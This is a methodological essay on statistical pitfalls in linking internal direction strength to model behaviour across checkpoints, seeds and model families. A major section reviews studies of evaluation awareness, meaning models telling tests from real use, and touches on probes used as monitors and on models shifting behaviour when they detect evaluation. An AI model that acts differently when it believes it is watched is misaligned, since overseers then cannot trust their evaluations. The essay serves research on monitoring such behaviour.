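An unexpected order is also weak evidence against a link, because measured onsets can come in the wrong order even when one task includes another by design. The researchers built some tasks by chaining simpler ones, such as turning a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalizing it. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combined task appeared no earlier than its parts, but in the other 22 it passed the threshold before at least one part did.

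The study also found a positive connection between representations and learning. For each task, the researchers computed a function vector, which summarizes the model's activations on prompts it answers correctly. They then predicted a combined task's learning curve from the curves of other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors and using none of the combined task's own accuracy scores. The mean R², the share of variation explained, was about 0.68 to 0.84 depending on the model.

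Tasks with similar internal vectors tend to have similar learning curves. The R² values alone probably overstate how much the vectors contribute, because most of the curves rise, so the average curve of the other tasks would already predict a rise. The size of the errors is more informative. In OLMo 2 7B, the mean absolute error was 0.068 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 0.208 when the researchers predicted from the simple tasks alone. The combined tasks evidently shared something that the curves of their parts didn't capture.

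### Detrending and differencing

Detrending means fitting a smooth curve to each measure, subtracting it, and comparing what is left. *On spurious regressions with trending variables* (2016) reanalyzes Yule's data in this way, adding a time trend to the regression and correcting for the dependence between successive errors. Both steps matter because, even after detrending, the usual tests can fail if errors persist from one checkpoint to the next.

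The choice of trend makes a large difference in real training runs. In *Why Does Train–Validation Separation Emerge?*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three language models on six tasks, with five runs for each combination. They measured how much gradients differed between training examples and compared this with the gap between training and validation accuracy. The table gives the average correlation within a run for their main measure.

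| Comparison | Mean correlation | Positive in how many of 90 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 0.841 | 90 |
| Linear trend removed | 0.772 | 89 |
| Quadratic trend removed | 0.468 | 82 |
| Logarithmic trend removed | 0.435 | 79 |
| Changes over one pass through the data | 0.587 | 85 |

Removing a linear trend left most of the correlation, while removing a curved trend almost halved it. The remaining correlation suggests that more than a smooth trend connects the measures. Li and colleagues also had better evidence from an intervention. When they made gradient sizes more similar across examples late in training, the accuracy gap shrank, mainly because the model fitted its training data less well.

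A low correlation after detrending doesn't prove there is no link. If a direction drives a behavior and both grow smoothly, detrending removes the real effect along with the confounds. A very flexible trend curve can remove almost all the variation.

Detrending can also create patterns. Subtracting a five-point moving average from random noise leaves remainders with correlations of −0.30 between neighbors and −0.35 between values two steps apart. *Theory-Guided Instance-Dependent Early Stopping via Second-Order Loss Dynamics* (2026) describes an early analysis that applied this procedure to loss curves and found correlations of −0.298 and −0.348, which looked like strong evidence of dependence over time. With a straight-line trend instead, the correlations were only −0.025 and −0.023. Running the whole analysis on simulated noise is an easy way to catch such errors.

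Differencing avoids having to choose a trend but emphasizes short-term changes, including measurement noise. It can also miss a delayed effect. If a behavior jumps one checkpoint after the direction does, their changes over the same intervals may not correlate. Granger and Newbold recommended differencing for series whose successive values are very similar, but doubted it would completely solve the problem. They suggested analyzing both levels and changes and interpreting the results together.

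Measures of finished models also share a trend with release date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found that removing a linear trend in release date lowered the average correlation between benchmarks only from 0.82 to 0.71.

### Adjusting for loss

A researcher can also remove the part of each measure that the loss predicts, instead of removing a trend in time. This is a partial correlation, computed by fitting both the direction's strength and the behavior to the loss, then correlating the residuals. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) uses a rank-based version over 148 checkpoints, adjusting for loss, training step and several measures of the model's local sensitivity. Its uncertainty intervals describe how stable the results are within the observed run, so they don't show what would happen in a new run.

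With few checkpoints, the adjustment leaves few degrees of freedom, so even a strong correlation may not be statistically significant. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, the sensitivity score had a partial correlation of 0.692 with a growth measure after adjustment for learning rate and update size, but with only ten checkpoints, the p-value was 0.057.

Adjusting for loss can also remove a real effect. If the concept helps the model predict text, a stronger direction lowers the loss, so subtracting everything the loss predicts also subtracts the direction's own contribution. The adjustment can also create a false relationship when the direction and the behavior are unrelated but each is associated with lower loss. Among checkpoints with the same loss, those with a stronger direction will then tend to show weaker behavior, because otherwise their loss would be lower still.

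Comparing checkpoints at equal loss avoids having to choose a formula. If one run reaches a loss of 3.0 at step 9,000 and another reaches it at step 11,000, the researcher compares the direction and behavior at those two checkpoints. Any difference in behavior cannot come from a difference in average loss. But the learning rates may differ at the two checkpoints, and the models may be better at predicting different kinds of text. Within one run, few checkpoints have equal loss if the loss falls steadily.

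### Placebo concepts

A placebo concept has no plausible connection with the behavior. The researcher measures its direction in the same way as that of the concept being tested and checks how closely it follows the behavior. If a harm direction correlates with refusal at 0.95, but directions for sports, weather and cooking correlate at 0.93 to 0.97, the harm direction follows refusal no more closely than unrelated directions do. This is one of the most useful controls because the researcher doesn't have to know which confounds are present or the shape of their trends.

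In *PolyPythias*, probe scores for seven tasks, including part of speech, sentiment and topic, followed similar curves in models of five sizes. Scores began to improve around step 1,000 and rose rapidly until around step 10,000, after which most leveled off. Accuracy on general benchmarks also improved mostly after step 1,000. A topic direction would therefore develop alongside many abilities that have nothing to do with topic.

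To use placebos as a formal test, the researcher ranks the real concept among them. With 19 placebos, the real concept has a 1 in 20 chance of ranking first if it is no different from the others. This calculation assumes that the placebos are similar to the real concept in early readability, room to improve and noise. A placebo that is already perfectly readable at step 0, for example, cannot show an increase, so including it makes the real concept look better than it should.

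Twenty placebos that all rise together provide much less information than twenty with varied curves. Closely related concepts make the placebo test harder, and the harm categories in Olmo 3 7B would have failed it because their curves nearly coincided. Random-label probes can't serve as placebos for timing because they usually stay near chance.

The researcher can also test the real direction against unrelated behaviors. If a harm direction correlates with arithmetic accuracy as strongly as with refusal, its correlation with refusal probably reflects general progress.

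### Testing which measure changes first

A lead-lag test shifts one series in time to find the shift that gives the strongest correlation with the other. A Granger test checks whether past values of one measure improve predictions of another beyond what that measure's own past provides. A positive result doesn't establish cause, since a third factor may affect both measures but reach the first one sooner. The result can also depend on how much the measures were smoothed.

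*Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (Xu, 2026) compared validation loss with a measure of how strongly recent weight updates concentrate in a few directions. The measure is a ratio computed over a moving window of updates between saved checkpoints. Xu removed a cubic trend from both series before searching for the lag between them. The table gives the results for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, with window length measured in updates.

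| Window | Lag with the strongest correlation | Does the ratio help predict loss? | Does loss help predict the ratio? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Loss leads by 1 checkpoint | p = 0.046 | p < 0.001 |
| 20 | No lag | p = 0.002 | p = 0.093 |
| 30 | Ratio leads by 2 checkpoints | p = 0.032 | p = 0.003 |

A researcher who used only the shortest window would conclude that loss leads. With the longest window, the lag suggests that the ratio leads, while the Granger test gives stronger evidence that loss predicts the ratio. The lag analysis also used a different ratio for the two longer windows, so window length isn't the only difference between the rows. The order also reversed in a 51-million-parameter model, where loss led by one checkpoint with a window of 10 and the ratio led by one with a window of 20.

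Xu interprets the change as a real feature of training, in which short and long windows capture different timescales. How researchers date the windows can also contribute. Xu's definition labels each window by its first update, so a longer window includes more updates from after its labeled date. If a study calculates lags from those labels, longer windows can appear to register changes before they happen. In the GPT-2 experiment, a switch to different training data also disturbed both measures.

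The same issue arises if someone smooths a direction's strength over five checkpoints before comparing it with an unsmoothed behavior. Smoothing both series the same way, using only past checkpoints, and repeating the test with several window lengths would make the result more credible. If the order in which the two rise changes with the window length, the study has not established which came first.

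### Repeated runs with different seeds

Checkpoints from one run share the same initial weights, data order and chance events during training, so they are not independent experiments. Li and colleagues therefore calculated a correlation within each run and treated each run as one observation. This shows more fairly how consistent the result is, but it doesn't remove a trend that all runs share. The invented curves a and b would correlate at 0.98 in every run, so even 90 positive correlations out of 90 could come from a common trend.

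Comparing runs at the same step removes the shared trend over training, because the learning rate, the number of tokens and the training stage are identical. Some runs may still be ahead of others on many measures at once, so placebo concepts remain useful.

The main public collections of training runs repeated with different seeds are small. MultiBERTs has 25 runs, but only five have intermediate checkpoints (28 each). Five runs are too few to link the timing of syntactic attention to grammar across seeds. *PolyPythias* has ten runs at each model size, so a correlation across them must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. A study needs about 29 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5.

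Low variation between runs makes the problem worse. Of the 50 runs in *PolyPythias*, only two had clearly unusual final accuracy, both 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training. If such runs score badly on every measure, they can create a correlation by themselves. Suppose eight runs vary by about one unit on two unrelated measures, and two failed runs are five units lower on both. The correlation across all ten is about 0.83. A plot of the individual runs would show this.

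However, models with similar average accuracy can get different questions right. *PolyPythias* measured agreement between the answers of models trained with different seeds, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5, although the models had similar accuracy. A researcher can therefore test whether a direction in one run predicts that run's answers better than it predicts another run's answers to the same questions. This test controls for question difficulty, which the Baichuan comparison did not.

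The amount of variation between seeds also depends on when in training they are compared. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-word predictions differed between seeds. Predictions converged sharply early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again, though small models never fully regained their earlier similarity. Predictions converged less reliably for rare words and content words, such as nouns and verbs, than for common words and function words. Seeds are therefore more likely to vary enough to study if they are compared during the divergence phase, on a behavior that depends on content words.

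On some tasks, training runs split into clear groups. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than they had seen in training. At many model sizes, some seeds did well and others did badly, with few in between. Across model sizes, performance could jump suddenly for one seed and change smoothly for another. Such tasks are useful for a co-variation test because the direction should be present in the successful runs and weak in the others, which gives a strong contrast. But successful runs also differ from the others in many other ways, so the groups provide much less evidence about a particular direction than the number of runs suggests.

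### Behavior that rises and falls

A behavior that reverses during training gives a sharper test, because a steadily rising confound would not reverse with it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* reports an extreme case in which OLMo 3 32B answered arithmetic questions after seeing examples whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3. Continuing the pattern would give 4 for the next question, but the correct answer was 8. Accuracy on this kind of problem was 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

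If a direction's AUROC rose steadily from 0.90 to 0.92 over those checkpoints, its correlation with accuracy would be less than 0.01. To match the behavior, the AUROC would have to fall and then recover. If it were equally likely to rise or fall between checkpoints, it would have a 1 in 32 chance of moving the same way as the behavior all five times. That calculation holds only if the researcher chose the direction and layer in advance.

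Most of the usual confounds, including the pretraining loss and benchmark scores, stayed stable while the behavior changed. A single further training step barely changed the answers, even with a high learning rate, so the reversals were not momentary effects of the latest update. Averaging the weights of five neighboring checkpoints reduced the swings but did not eliminate them. These checkpoints therefore allow something close to a comparison at equal loss, which a smooth training curve rarely provides.

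Another test in that study would suit a truth direction. The model saw examples of obviously true and false claims, then had to judge surprising ones, such as the claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year. Its performance rose and fell during pretraining. A researcher could refit a truth direction at each checkpoint and measure how well it separates surprising truths from common misconceptions. If the separation fell whenever the model began to rely on what merely sounded true, that would be much better evidence than two rising curves. If it stayed high, the model's answers must have changed for some other reason.

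A shared cause remains possible even then. The researchers suspect that the data in each stretch of training determine which of several ways of answering the model uses. The same data could weaken a direction and independently change the answers. Measuring placebo concepts at the same checkpoints would help, because a general disturbance should move many of them too. Measuring the same behavior on other datasets would also help. The swings often differed between datasets, so a direction tied to the behavior on one dataset should track it more closely there than on the others.

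## Comparisons across model sizes and model families

Fully trained models differ in size, training data and ancestry, and any of these differences can make a direction and a behavior rise together. Two studies of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from real use, have conflicting results on the effect of size, partly because they included different models.

### A power law for evaluation awareness

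Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, asked whether larger models distinguish tests from real use more strongly in their activations. In every layer of each model, they fitted a difference-of-means direction to 203 synthetic examples, such as a question about whether the model knows it is undergoing an evaluation, with "yes" and "no" as possible answers. They then applied the direction to 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), half labeled as testing and half as deployment, and averaged each prompt's score over its tokens. The best layer represented the model. Across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, they reported a power law:

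d = c × N^k

Here d is the strength of the signal, N is the number of parameters, and c and k are constants. With k = 0.26, for example, a model with 70 times as many parameters would have a signal about three times as strong.

The distance of the AUROC from 0.5 is called d. An AUROC of 0.3 means the direction mostly ranks the prompts in the wrong order. Reversing the direction gives 0.7, and d is 0.2 in both cases. Ignoring the sign makes some sense, because it isn't clear in advance which end of a direction fitted to synthetic questions should mean "test" on ordinary prompts. But anyone who wants to use the direction as a monitor needs to know the sign. Random error also inflates d. If the direction carried no information, the AUROC on these 400 prompts would still differ from 0.5 by about 0.02 on average. Choosing the best layer inflates d further, and larger models usually have more layers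 to choose from.

A power law in this measure also cannot hold at every model size, because d cannot exceed 0.5. If d were 0.1 at 1 billion parameters and k were 0.26, the curve would reach that limit at about 500 billion parameters. Chaudhary and colleagues draw a smoothed trend line through their results but give no exponent and don't compare the power law with other curves.

The count of 15 models appears to include Qwen 2.5 models that the researchers tested but left out of the main analysis. They name ten others: five sizes of Gemma 3, two each of Phi-3 and Llama 3.1, and GPT-OSS-20B. Only Gemma 3 has more than two sizes, so the other families can't show whether the rise is smooth. The researchers also call the largest Gemma an outlier because its layers followed a different pattern from those of the smaller ones.

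The researchers excluded Qwen because its signal peaked in unusual layers. They linked this to reports of benchmark contamination, in which a model sees test questions during training. Qwen's signal also didn't grow with model size. Leaving out a family whose results don't fit the trend makes the trend look more general than it is, unless the exclusion rule is set before measuring and applied to every family.

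GPT-OSS-20B scored substantially higher with its default chat template than with two alternatives, so some of the differences between families may also reflect how well the chosen prompt format suits each model.

### Denser sampling within families

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used the same synthetic examples and SAD prompts on 11 models. Manek also asked each model whether each prompt was more likely to come from an evaluation or from real deployment. In the table, relative depth is the position of the best layer, near 0 at the start of the network and 1 at the end.

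| Model | Probe AUROC | Relative depth | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
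| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

AUROC does not rise consistently with model size in these families. In Qwen, it rises to 0.792 at 3 billion parameters, drops to 0.690 at 7 billion and then partly recovers. In Gemma 2, it falls from 0.756 to 0.586. An AUROC near 0.75 on 400 prompts has a standard error of about 0.024, so Qwen's drop between 3 and 7 billion parameters is about three standard errors of the difference and unlikely to be noise. The difference between Qwen's two largest models could easily be noise.

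The earlier evidence of contamination in Qwen came from mathematics benchmarks, so Manek checked the SAD prompts themselves. When the models received the first 60% of a question, their continuations barely overlapped with the real text. Average overlap scores ranged from 0.114 to 0.158 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no clear difference between families. All 11 models also assigned these prompts a lower probability per token than similar prompts from the same dataset. Memorization is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the models may have learned about AI testing from other text.

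These results rule out a universal law, but they don't refute the rise in Gemma 3, because Qwen 2.5 is the only family both studies tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested both Gemma generations with the same kind of direction on part of SAD. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, AUROC rose from 0.680 at 1 billion parameters to 0.755 at 4 billion and 0.810 at 12 billion, which agrees with Chaudhary and colleagues. The base versions scored 0.761, 0.773 and 0.696 at the same sizes, so the rise depended on fine-tuning.

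The instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 models scored 0.860 and 0.696, close to Manek's values. But Gemma 2 improved from 2 to 9 billion parameters in both the base and instruction-tuned versions, whereas Manek found a drop of almost 0.1. Evidently, researchers cannot yet rely on the direction of the size effect in Gemma 2.

Manek keeps the layer with the highest AUROC, while the earlier study by Chaudhary and colleagues keeps the one farthest from 0.5. This difference could matter a lot, because a layer with an AUROC of 0.2 would count as a strong signal under the earlier study's rule and as nothing under Manek's. Layers with an AUROC below 0.5 are probably common, since the average over all layers was below 0.5 in 12 of the models that Nayan and colleagues probed.

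All these scores also depend on how well a direction fitted to synthetic questions transfers to SAD. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the transferred direction scored 0.707, while a logistic-regression probe that Nayan and colleagues trained on SAD prompts scored 0.996 on held-out prompts. The activations therefore separate the two classes almost completely, and a trend in the transferred score across model sizes may reflect changes in how well the synthetic questions match the SAD prompts.

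### The best layer moves with size

Manek's other main finding is that the best layer shifts with model size. In Qwen, it is near the end of the network at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and near the start at 14 and 32 billion. Gemma 2 shows a smaller shift in the same direction, and Llama 3.2 shows none. Comparing all sizes at one relative depth would therefore make a change in location look like a change in strength.

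In Qwen 14B, the direction may be detecting the vocabulary of test questions, as the harmfulness directions in Olmo 3 7B did at step 0. This requires no awareness of the context, and it fits the results better than Manek's suggestion that larger models may encode the distinction more abstractly, as a property of the whole prompt, and so make it readable earlier. The model has 48 layers and Manek counts them from 1, so a relative depth of 0.021 means the first layer. Manek reads the activations before each layer's attention step, so at the first layer each activation is still the token's starting list of numbers, and no information has passed between tokens. Averaging the scores over a prompt then amounts to a weighted word count.

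### Six correlations from one table

Manek compares probe AUROC with accuracy in each family but doesn't report a correlation between them. The table contains enough to calculate one. For Gemma 2, the two averages are 0.667 and 0.629, and the three models differ from them by (0.089, 0.141), (−0.007, −0.019) and (−0.081, −0.122). The correlation is the sum of the products divided by the square root of the two sums of squares:

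0.0226 / √(0.0145 × 0.0351) = 1.00

The same formula gives very different answers for other ways of grouping the models.

| Models compared | Number of points | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 11 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 6 | −0.73 |
| Gemma 2 | 3 | +1.00 |
| Llama 3.2 | 2 | −1.00 |
| Averages of the three families | 3 | −1.00 |
| All models, after subtracting family averages | 11 | +0.29 |

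The direction and the behavior have a strong negative correlation in one family and an almost perfect positive one in another, so the pooled value of −0.09 is misleading in suggesting that they are unrelated. The pooled value is also affected by differences between families, since Gemma 2 has the lowest average AUROC and the highest average accuracy. Subtracting the family averages removes these differences and gives +0.29, but interpreting that value still requires assuming that one relationship holds in all families. It is positive mainly because the two measures vary together so strongly in Gemma 2.

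The separate correlations are not reliable either. Llama's −1.00 comes from only two models, and any two models with different scores give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. With three unrelated points from a normal distribution, the correlation is beyond ±0.9 about 29% of the time. Gemma's value is closer to 1 than that and would occur by chance about 3% of the time. But each measure in Gemma also has a correlation of about −1.00 with the logarithm of model size, so anything else that declines with size would correlate with the behavior just as strongly.

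For Qwen, the 95% confidence interval is about −0.97 to +0.21, and the p-value is about 0.10. For all 11 models, the interval is −0.65 to +0.54, even if one wrongly treats them as independent. Leaving out a single model can change the sign of the estimate, which is −0.30 without Gemma 2 2B and +0.07 without Llama 3.2 1B, a model that gave a usable answer to only 60% of the prompts.

Nayan and colleagues studied a larger sample of 37 models from seven families. They measured behavior by asking models to classify 500 chat transcripts as tests or real use. The rank correlation between this measure and the probe signal was −0.11, which is not significant. A strong positive relationship across models is therefore unlikely, but this correlation also pools the families and could hide different relationships within them.

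The behavioral measure also depended heavily on prompt format. The instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 0.676 to 0.508 on prompts that paired each format (benchmark or casual) with each purpose (test or real). A direction that encoded "this is a test" might therefore fail to match the first score, because that score partly reflected format.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell tests from deployment, and separates this from the propensity to consider the question unprompted and change behavior. It measures only the ability, and the 12 models it tests distinguish the two settings with AUROCs above 0.75. A direction that matches how well models identify tests when asked may not match their propensity to act unprompted, which safety researchers often care about more.

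### The general capability factor

Larger and better-trained models tend to score higher on most tests. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) measured this tendency in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* by applying principal component analysis to benchmark scores for 77 base models from 21 families. The benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three together explained about 97%.

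The first component is a weighted average of all the benchmarks, and Ruan and colleagues interpret it as general capability. The second emphasizes mathematics and code, and the third mainly programming. Earlier analyses had found similar patterns. Ruan and colleagues report that Ilić found one factor that explained 85% of performance on two leaderboards.

Within a family, Ruan and colleagues found that the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9):

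S = θ × log C + ν

Here S is capability and C is the number of arithmetic operations in training, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some training recipes turn compute into capability more efficiently. A single formula for all families then predicts performance on harder tasks from capability. This is an observational scaling law, which requires only public models and their scores, with no new training runs. Using models weaker than GPT-3.5, the researchers accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent.

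Correlations with general capability help forecasters but confound co-variation tests. Suppose a direction's strength and a behavior each have a correlation of 0.9 with general capability and no other connection. Their correlation with each other is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Any direction that strengthens with scale will correlate with any ability that improves with scale, so a correlation of 0.8 across models may be only the expected background level. Measuring directions for placebo concepts in the same models would show how high that level is.

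### Adjusting for capability

The partial correlation that researchers use to adjust for loss also works for general capability. If d is the direction's strength, b the behavior and g general capability, the formula is

r(d, b | g) = [r(d, b) − r(d, g) × r(b, g)] / √{[1 − r(d, g)²] × [1 − r(b, g)²]}

The table applies it to four invented cases.

| Case | r(d, b) | r(d, g) | r(b, g) | Adjusted r |
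|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only capability links d and b | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| The same, but the benchmarks measure capability imperfectly | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| Capability strengthens d, and d drives b | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| The same, but d follows capability almost perfectly | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.891 | 0.28 |

In the case with imperfect benchmarks, the measured score has a correlation of 0.9 with true capability, so adjusting for it still leaves a correlation of 0.45 between two measures with no direct link. That correlation would be statistically significant with 30 independent models. Using a broad set of benchmarks reduces the error, but the set should exclude tests of the behavior itself. Otherwise, the adjustment removes part of what the researcher wants to explain.

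The last two cases have a real effect of the same size. In both, more capable models develop a stronger direction, and the direction produces the behavior. Adjusting for capability leaves only the variation in the direction that capability doesn't predict. When the direction closely follows capability, little of that variation remains, and a study would need about 100 independent models for an 80% chance of detecting the remaining correlation of 0.28. A near-zero result after adjustment is then much weaker evidence against a real effect.

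Adjusting for benchmark scores, like adjusting for loss, removes a real effect when the concept itself raises those scores. This would happen if a truth direction helped a model answer factual questions.

Many studies instead adjust for model size, which is easier to obtain than benchmark scores but less suitable. Nayan and colleagues found that models better at detecting tests changed their behavior less when someone reframed harmful requests. The correlation was −0.79, and −0.77 after adjusting for the logarithm of the number of parameters. It isn't surprising that the adjustment changed little, because detection improved by only about 0.07 AUROC for each tenfold increase in size. Instruction tuning mattered more, raising AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17 within families. The correlation was still −0.74 among instruction-tuned models alone, which is better evidence that it doesn't come from mixing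 them with base models. But two models of equal size can differ greatly in capability, so the researchers would have to adjust for benchmark scores to test whether capability explains the correlation.

### Related models are not independent data points

Biologists faced a similar problem when comparing traits across species. Felsenstein (1985), in *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, pointed out that closely related species resemble each other because they inherited the same traits, so each one adds less information than an independent data point would. For eight species in four pairs of close relatives, a test for a linear relationship appears to have six degrees of freedom but has closer to two.

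One of Felsenstein's examples has 40 species in two groups of 20. Two traits evolve independently in a simulation, and they show no relationship within either group. But the groups happen to differ in their averages for both traits, and any two points lie on a line, so an ordinary regression on all 40 species finds a significant slope. Felsenstein calculates that the data contain closer to 3 independent points than 40. Using rank correlations or randomly sampling species from the two groups doesn't fix the problem.

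Model families can produce the same error. If a study has n models in families of m members each, the effective number of points for a correlation is roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ₁ × ρ₂]

where ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations between members of the same family on the two measures. With 36 models in six families and both correlations at 0.8, the effective number is 36/4.2, or about 9. The correlation needed for significance at the 5% level then rises from 0.33 to about 0.67.

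Felsenstein notes that comparisons need no correction for relatedness if traits adapt almost instantly to current conditions and retain no trace of ancestry. A behavior that fine-tuning sets from scratch might nearly meet this condition. The patterns in Manek's table differ between families, which suggests that evaluation awareness is not such a behavior.

### Reconstructing model ancestry

Models from different families can still be related, because some developers fine-tune another company's model and others train on overlapping collections of web text. *PhyloLM* (Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri, 2024) uses a method from genetics to estimate how closely models are related from their outputs alone. It treats each prompt as a gene and each possible continuation as a variant of that gene. For each model, it collects 32 continuations of each of 128 short prompts and compares their first four characters,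 since models split text into tokens differently.

The similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

where P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies of each continuation in the two models, and the sums run over all prompts and continuations. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible continuations. One model produces them 75% and 25% of the time, and the other produces each half the time. Then S = 0.5/√(0.625 × 0.5), or about 0.89. The distance is −log S, or about 0.11, and an algorithm turns all the distances into a family tree.

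Yax and colleagues applied this method to 111 open and 45 closed models. For five fine-tuned descendants of Mistral 7B with known histories, the tree branched correctly. Most larger families also formed clusters. But the OPT, Pythia and Falcon models mixed with one another, and they note that OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were trained on versions of the same web collection, Common Crawl. A study that counted these as three independent families would probably overestimate the strength of its evidence.

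The distances also predicted benchmark scores in families left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.68 between predicted and actual scores. Within individual families, the average correlation was 0.64. So a model's performance can be predicted fairly well from how closely it is related to other models, as we would expect if performance depended on shared training.

Similar outputs don't prove common ancestry, however. The prompts came from mathematical and programming texts, where two capable models may give the same continuation because it is correct. Felsenstein warned about a related circularity, in which a researcher who infers the tree from the same traits being tested for correlation may be unable to separate ancestry from correlation. Prompts unrelated to the behavior would be safer, and developers' records of base models and training data would be better still.

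### Contrasts between close relatives

Felsenstein proposed analyzing differences between related species instead of the species' own values. If two species split from a common ancestor, the difference between them arose after the split. The researcher divides each difference by its expected spread, which grows with the square root of the time since the split, then does the same for the estimated ancestors further down the tree. A tree of n species gives n − 1 of these scaled differences, called independent contrasts, which can be used in an ordinary correlation.

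Felsenstein's method requires an accurate evolutionary tree and a model of how traits change. Huey, Garland and Turelli (2019), in *Revisiting a Key Innovation in Evolutionary Biology*, recall that some physiologists were openly hostile to it, and one complained that it was "killing comparative physiology". The method became standard within about a decade, helped by genetic data and software. Later methods estimate how strongly ancestry affects each trait instead of assuming it. One such method multiplies the expected similarity between relatives by a number, where 0 means that ancestry has no effect and 1 means that it has the full effect Felsenstein's model predicts.

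The genetic analogy fits language models only loosely. Models of different sizes in one family usually share a training recipe rather than descend from one another, and the ancestors of fine-tuned models are still available for testing. No one has a good theory of how much change to expect between models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. Felsenstein describes a simpler method for such cases, suggested by a student, which is to choose separate pairs of close relatives and count how often both traits differ in the same direction.

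Manek's table gives five such pairs of neighboring sizes. AUROC and accuracy move in the same direction between Qwen 14B and 32B and between Gemma 2B and 9B, but in opposite directions in the other two Qwen pairs and in the Llama pair. Two agreements out of five are no evidence of a link. Even five agreements would have given a p-value of 0.06, so a two-sided test needs at least six pairs to reach significance at the 5% level.

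Comparing models within a family removes most differences in data and architecture, but the larger model is still usually more capable. Comparing a base model with its instruction-tuned version also holds size and pretraining constant. The probe scores from Nayan and colleagues include 11 such pairs. The direction became stronger in four and weaker in seven, with an average change of about −0.002, although instruction tuning generally improved the models' detection of tests. This is better evidence than the pooled correlation that the strength of this direction doesn't explain the improvement. Instruction tuning may instead have made the models better at answering the question. The comparison is limited because the probe and the behavioral test were run on different texts.

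A single contrast can also be too little evidence for a general claim. Huey and colleagues give the example of a physiologist who compares a muskrat with a guinea pig to study the effects of diving. Differences between the two might have other causes, because guinea pigs are also domesticated and come from high altitudes, and the two lineages separated tens of millions of years ago. Comparing one model that has a behavior with one that lacks it raises the same problem. Several families in which the behavior and the direction both changed would be much more convincing than several models that inherited one such change.

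### A precedent from brain imaging

Neuroscientists have argued over a similar correlation. Language models that are better at predicting the next word are also better at predicting brain activity in people who listen to or read language. Some researchers took this as evidence for predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input.

In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) repeated the comparison with 97 sets of activations and word representations from language models, translation systems and other language software. Five people each listened to about five hours of stories in a brain scanner. For each set, they trained a regression to predict the response at every location in the brain and tested it on a new story. Across the 97 sets, the accuracy of the brain predictions correlated at 0.847 with how well the representations predicted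 the next word.

Antonello and Huth then tested other explanations. A representation's ability to predict the other 96, which they call generality, had a correlation of 0.864 with its brain score. Its ability to predict the internal features of an English-to-German translation system had a correlation of 0.780 with that score. Treating the correlation with next-word prediction as evidence that the brain predicts words would also suggest that the brain translates English into German, even though none of the participants spoke fluent German. Antonello and Huth propose that representations fit the brain well when they contain many kinds of useful linguistic information, which also helps with prediction and translation.

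The German comparison serves as a placebo test, and generality plays much the same role as general capability does across benchmarks. Generality had a slightly higher correlation than next-word prediction, but the difference wasn't significant, so it doesn't show that generality is the right explanation. The 97 representations also came from only about 14 models and other sources, and many were layers of the same network, so they are related in the way Felsenstein describes. Repeatedly drawing subsets of 70, as the researchers did, doesn't make them independent.

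Antonello and Huth's comparison of layers within GPT-2 avoids some of these problems. The last layers predicted the next word best, but the brain score peaked about 60 to 80% of the way through the network. They then fitted the brain data with layer 9 of the small model, with layer 12 (its last), and with both together. Adding layer 12 to layer 9 explained no significant additional variation anywhere in the cortex. If next-word prediction itself produced the match, one would expect layer 12 to explain some additional variation. They claim only that the original correlation doesn't support predictive coding, not that this result refutes it.

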